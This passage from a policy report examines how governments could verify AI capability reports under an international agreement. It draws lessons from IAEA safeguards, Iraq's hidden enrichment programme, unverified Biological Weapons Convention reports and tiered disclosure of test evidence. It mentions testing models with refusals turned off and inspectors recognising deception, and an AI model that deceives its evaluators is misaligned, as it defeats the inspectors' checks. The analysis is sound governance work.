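| Supervised access | Records and interviews may reveal missing models | Good, if inspectors choose what to examine | The best available, but no upper bound on capability | Voluntary tests and a confidential-computing pilot; no international right of access |
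| Chips and electricity | Good for large runs at known sites | Good for compute only | None | Inspectors could count chips now; most other methods are only proposed |

A country that wanted to cheat would look for the weakest check. If inspectors had a 95% chance of detecting a false report from a declared data centre but only a 20% chance of finding a hidden data centre, the country would train its secret model at the hidden site. Baker and colleagues therefore judge a verification system by its least reliable part. Spending more on checking declared sites would help little if governments could not find hidden ones.

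In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) estimate that states could already verify an agreement to share knowledge of AI risks, subject to political limits. They think states cannot yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but might be able to after five years of serious work. A reporting agreement would require both kinds of verification. Governments can already check a report on a released model, but to check a promise to report every large model, they would need to know what the data centres are doing.

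*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by an international group that includes Chinese researchers, also cautions that some of the available methods are less developed than others. It recommends joint research so that both countries can trust the tools. Joint research would take longer than adopting American equipment, but Chinese officials are unlikely to accept a monitoring device that only American engineers have examined.

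### Nuclear safeguards and the discovery in Iraq

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has the most developed system for checking national declarations about a dangerous technology. Countries without nuclear weapons that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty must declare their nuclear material and let inspectors check it. The inspectors compare the amount they measure with the amount the records imply:

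expected stock = opening stock + receipts − shipments

If a plant starts with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships 15, it should have 105. If inspectors find only 97, the missing 8 kilograms are what the IAEA considers potentially enough for one bomb. Seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved material between visits. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) explains that the agency can also request a special inspection when it lacks the information it needs.

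Iraq showed the weakness of focusing on declared material. IAEA inspectors regularly visited declared facilities at Iraq's Tuwaitha nuclear centre during the 1980s and found no diversion. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, some of it in undeclared buildings on the same site. The agency had been checking the accuracy of Iraq's declarations but had no way to establish that Iraq had declared everything.

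In response, the IAEA adopted the Model Additional Protocol in 1997. Countries that accept it give the agency much more information about their nuclear activities and let inspectors visit undeclared locations at short notice. Inspectors can also wipe surfaces and analyse the dust for traces of enriched uranium. About 140 countries now have a protocol in force, but it still depends on the country's cooperation. Iran stopped applying its protocol in February 2021, and the agency lost track of Iran's production of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

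#### What carries over to AI

AI agreements could include the same combination of declarations, inspections and a right to visit undeclared sites. Inspectors could also track advanced chips from the factory, much as the IAEA tracks nuclear material. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced chips, that three firms make the memory they need, and that one Dutch company, ASML, makes the printing machines needed to produce them. As long as production stays this concentrated, inspectors would have few factories to watch.

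The comparison with nuclear material fails when inspectors try to track chips or measure a finished model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that border detectors can find radioactive material but not AI chips. A smuggler could send a model's weights abroad without crossing a border. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb also changes little from year to year, whereas developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power.

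Nuclear inspectors can rely on instruments. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the outwardly identical SS-25. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons, because the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one. No comparable instrument exists for measuring what an AI model can do. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that inspectors can verify a system's capabilities only if they are as capable as the system itself. That seems too strong for tests with an objective result, such as whether an exploit works, but it is a fair concern for tests that require the inspector to invent an attack or recognise deception.

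### Biological weapons reports that nobody verifies

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. Its members agreed in 1986 to exchange reports on matters such as high-security laboratories and unusual disease outbreaks. They wanted to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions", a phrase that a United Nations official read to members in 2025. Later conferences have called on every member to report each year.

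About 70 of the Biological Weapons Convention's 163 parties (43%) submitted reports in 2010, and the share was still only about half in the early 2020s. Members also decide whether the public may read their reports, according to UNODA's *CBM statistics* (2024). *BWC Confidence-Building Measures* (Shearer, Potter and colleagues, 2024) adds that few people analyse the reports and that it is unclear whether they are complete and accurate.

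The Soviet Union took part in the first exchange of annual reports in 1987 while secretly running the largest biological weapons programme in history. Western governments learned of its scale from Vladimir Pasechnik, a scientist who defected in 1989. The reporting system had not exposed the deception, but in 1992 Russia used one of the annual reports to admit that the programme had existed.

In 2001, the United States rejected a draft agreement on verifying compliance with the convention. A working group has since returned to the subject. Its mandate, as reproduced by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR, 2026), includes "measures on compliance and verification".

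An international AI template without checks would have the same weaknesses as the biological reports. Some governments or companies would not reply, and others could send false answers. AI is a little easier to check when developers publish a model's weights. Closed and internal models are much closer to the biological case, because outsiders have only the developer's word and whatever intelligence they can gather.

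### Checking a report without revealing its secrets

A detailed capability report could help a competitor copy the model if it lists the training data and methods, or help a thief steal the weights if it describes how the company guards them. Test records could contain a working exploit or instructions for growing a dangerous virus. Harack and colleagues call the general problem the transparency-security tradeoff, because evidence that reassures other countries may make the country that supplies it less secure.

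Nuclear inspectors face the same conflict when they check whether an object is a real warhead. They need enough information to rule out a fake, but the warhead's owner must not reveal its design. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes this conflict as a longstanding obstacle to verifying that countries have dismantled their weapons. One solution is to put a device between the sensor and the inspector that shows only whether the object passed. Confidential computing would do something similar for AI.

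The information an inspector takes away can be tiny compared with the model. DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters take up about 5.4 trillion bits when stored at 8 bits each. A file of 1,000 test scores at 10 bits each takes up 10,000 bits, too few to smuggle out a useful part of the model. But the file could still hide a one-line description of a new training method, which could be valuable, so both sides would have to inspect the program that produced the scores.

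#### Who receives what

Governments could divide the evidence into tiers and give the most sensitive parts to the fewest people:

| Tier | Evidence | Who sees it | What they can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Training compute, overall scores and test conditions | Everyone | Whether the claims fit public evidence and tests of released weights |
| Government | Detailed scores, number of internal models, chips and electricity used | Testing institutes in participating countries | Whether the figures agree with one another and with intelligence |
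| Supervised | The model, test questions and original records | A few named inspectors, at the laboratory or a trusted data centre | Whether a new test gives a similar or higher score |
| Withheld | Copies of weights, training code, working exploits and laboratory instructions | Nobody outside the company | Nothing directly |

Limiting the number of recipients matters because any of them could leak a report. If each has an independent 2% chance of doing so in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with five recipients and 55% with 40. A large group such as the United Nations would therefore be poorly suited to receive detailed cyberattack results, although its members could receive the public tier.

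The company could also give governments a digital fingerprint of its complete test records on the day it filed the report. Inspectors who arrived months later could use it to confirm that nobody had altered the records since. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about their contents, but it would not prove that the company had recorded its tests honestly.

#### Whether enough remains to verify

For a downloadable model, the public tier may be enough to check the report's accuracy and the strength of its tests. If the Shanghai company published its weights, CAISI could obtain the browser flaws or similar ones, run the tests with the model's refusals turned off and compare the scores, without needing the company's private records.

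If the model were closed, officials could use the public and government tiers only to judge whether the company's claims were plausible. They might notice that the declared chips could not have performed the declared training, but they could not tell whether the model had built 3 exploits or 13. For that they would need the supervised tier, where inspectors could repeat the tests and leave with only the scores. The company could keep most of its secrets in the laboratory without weakening that check.

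Checking whether a report is complete depends much less on how detailed it is. If a company left out a second model, that model would be missing from both the redacted and unredacted versions, so inspectors would have to find it through chip records, interviews or intelligence. They might need to know only that the model existed and how much computing it had used, and the company could reveal both without explaining how it trained the model.

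China's Data Security Law could prevent the company from sharing even the government tier without official permission, and the United States might refuse to let Chinese inspectors test an unreleased American model. If both governments withheld the supervised tier, each could still test the other's downloadable models and look for large data centres. But their reports on closed models would be much like those exchanged under the Biological Weapons Convention.
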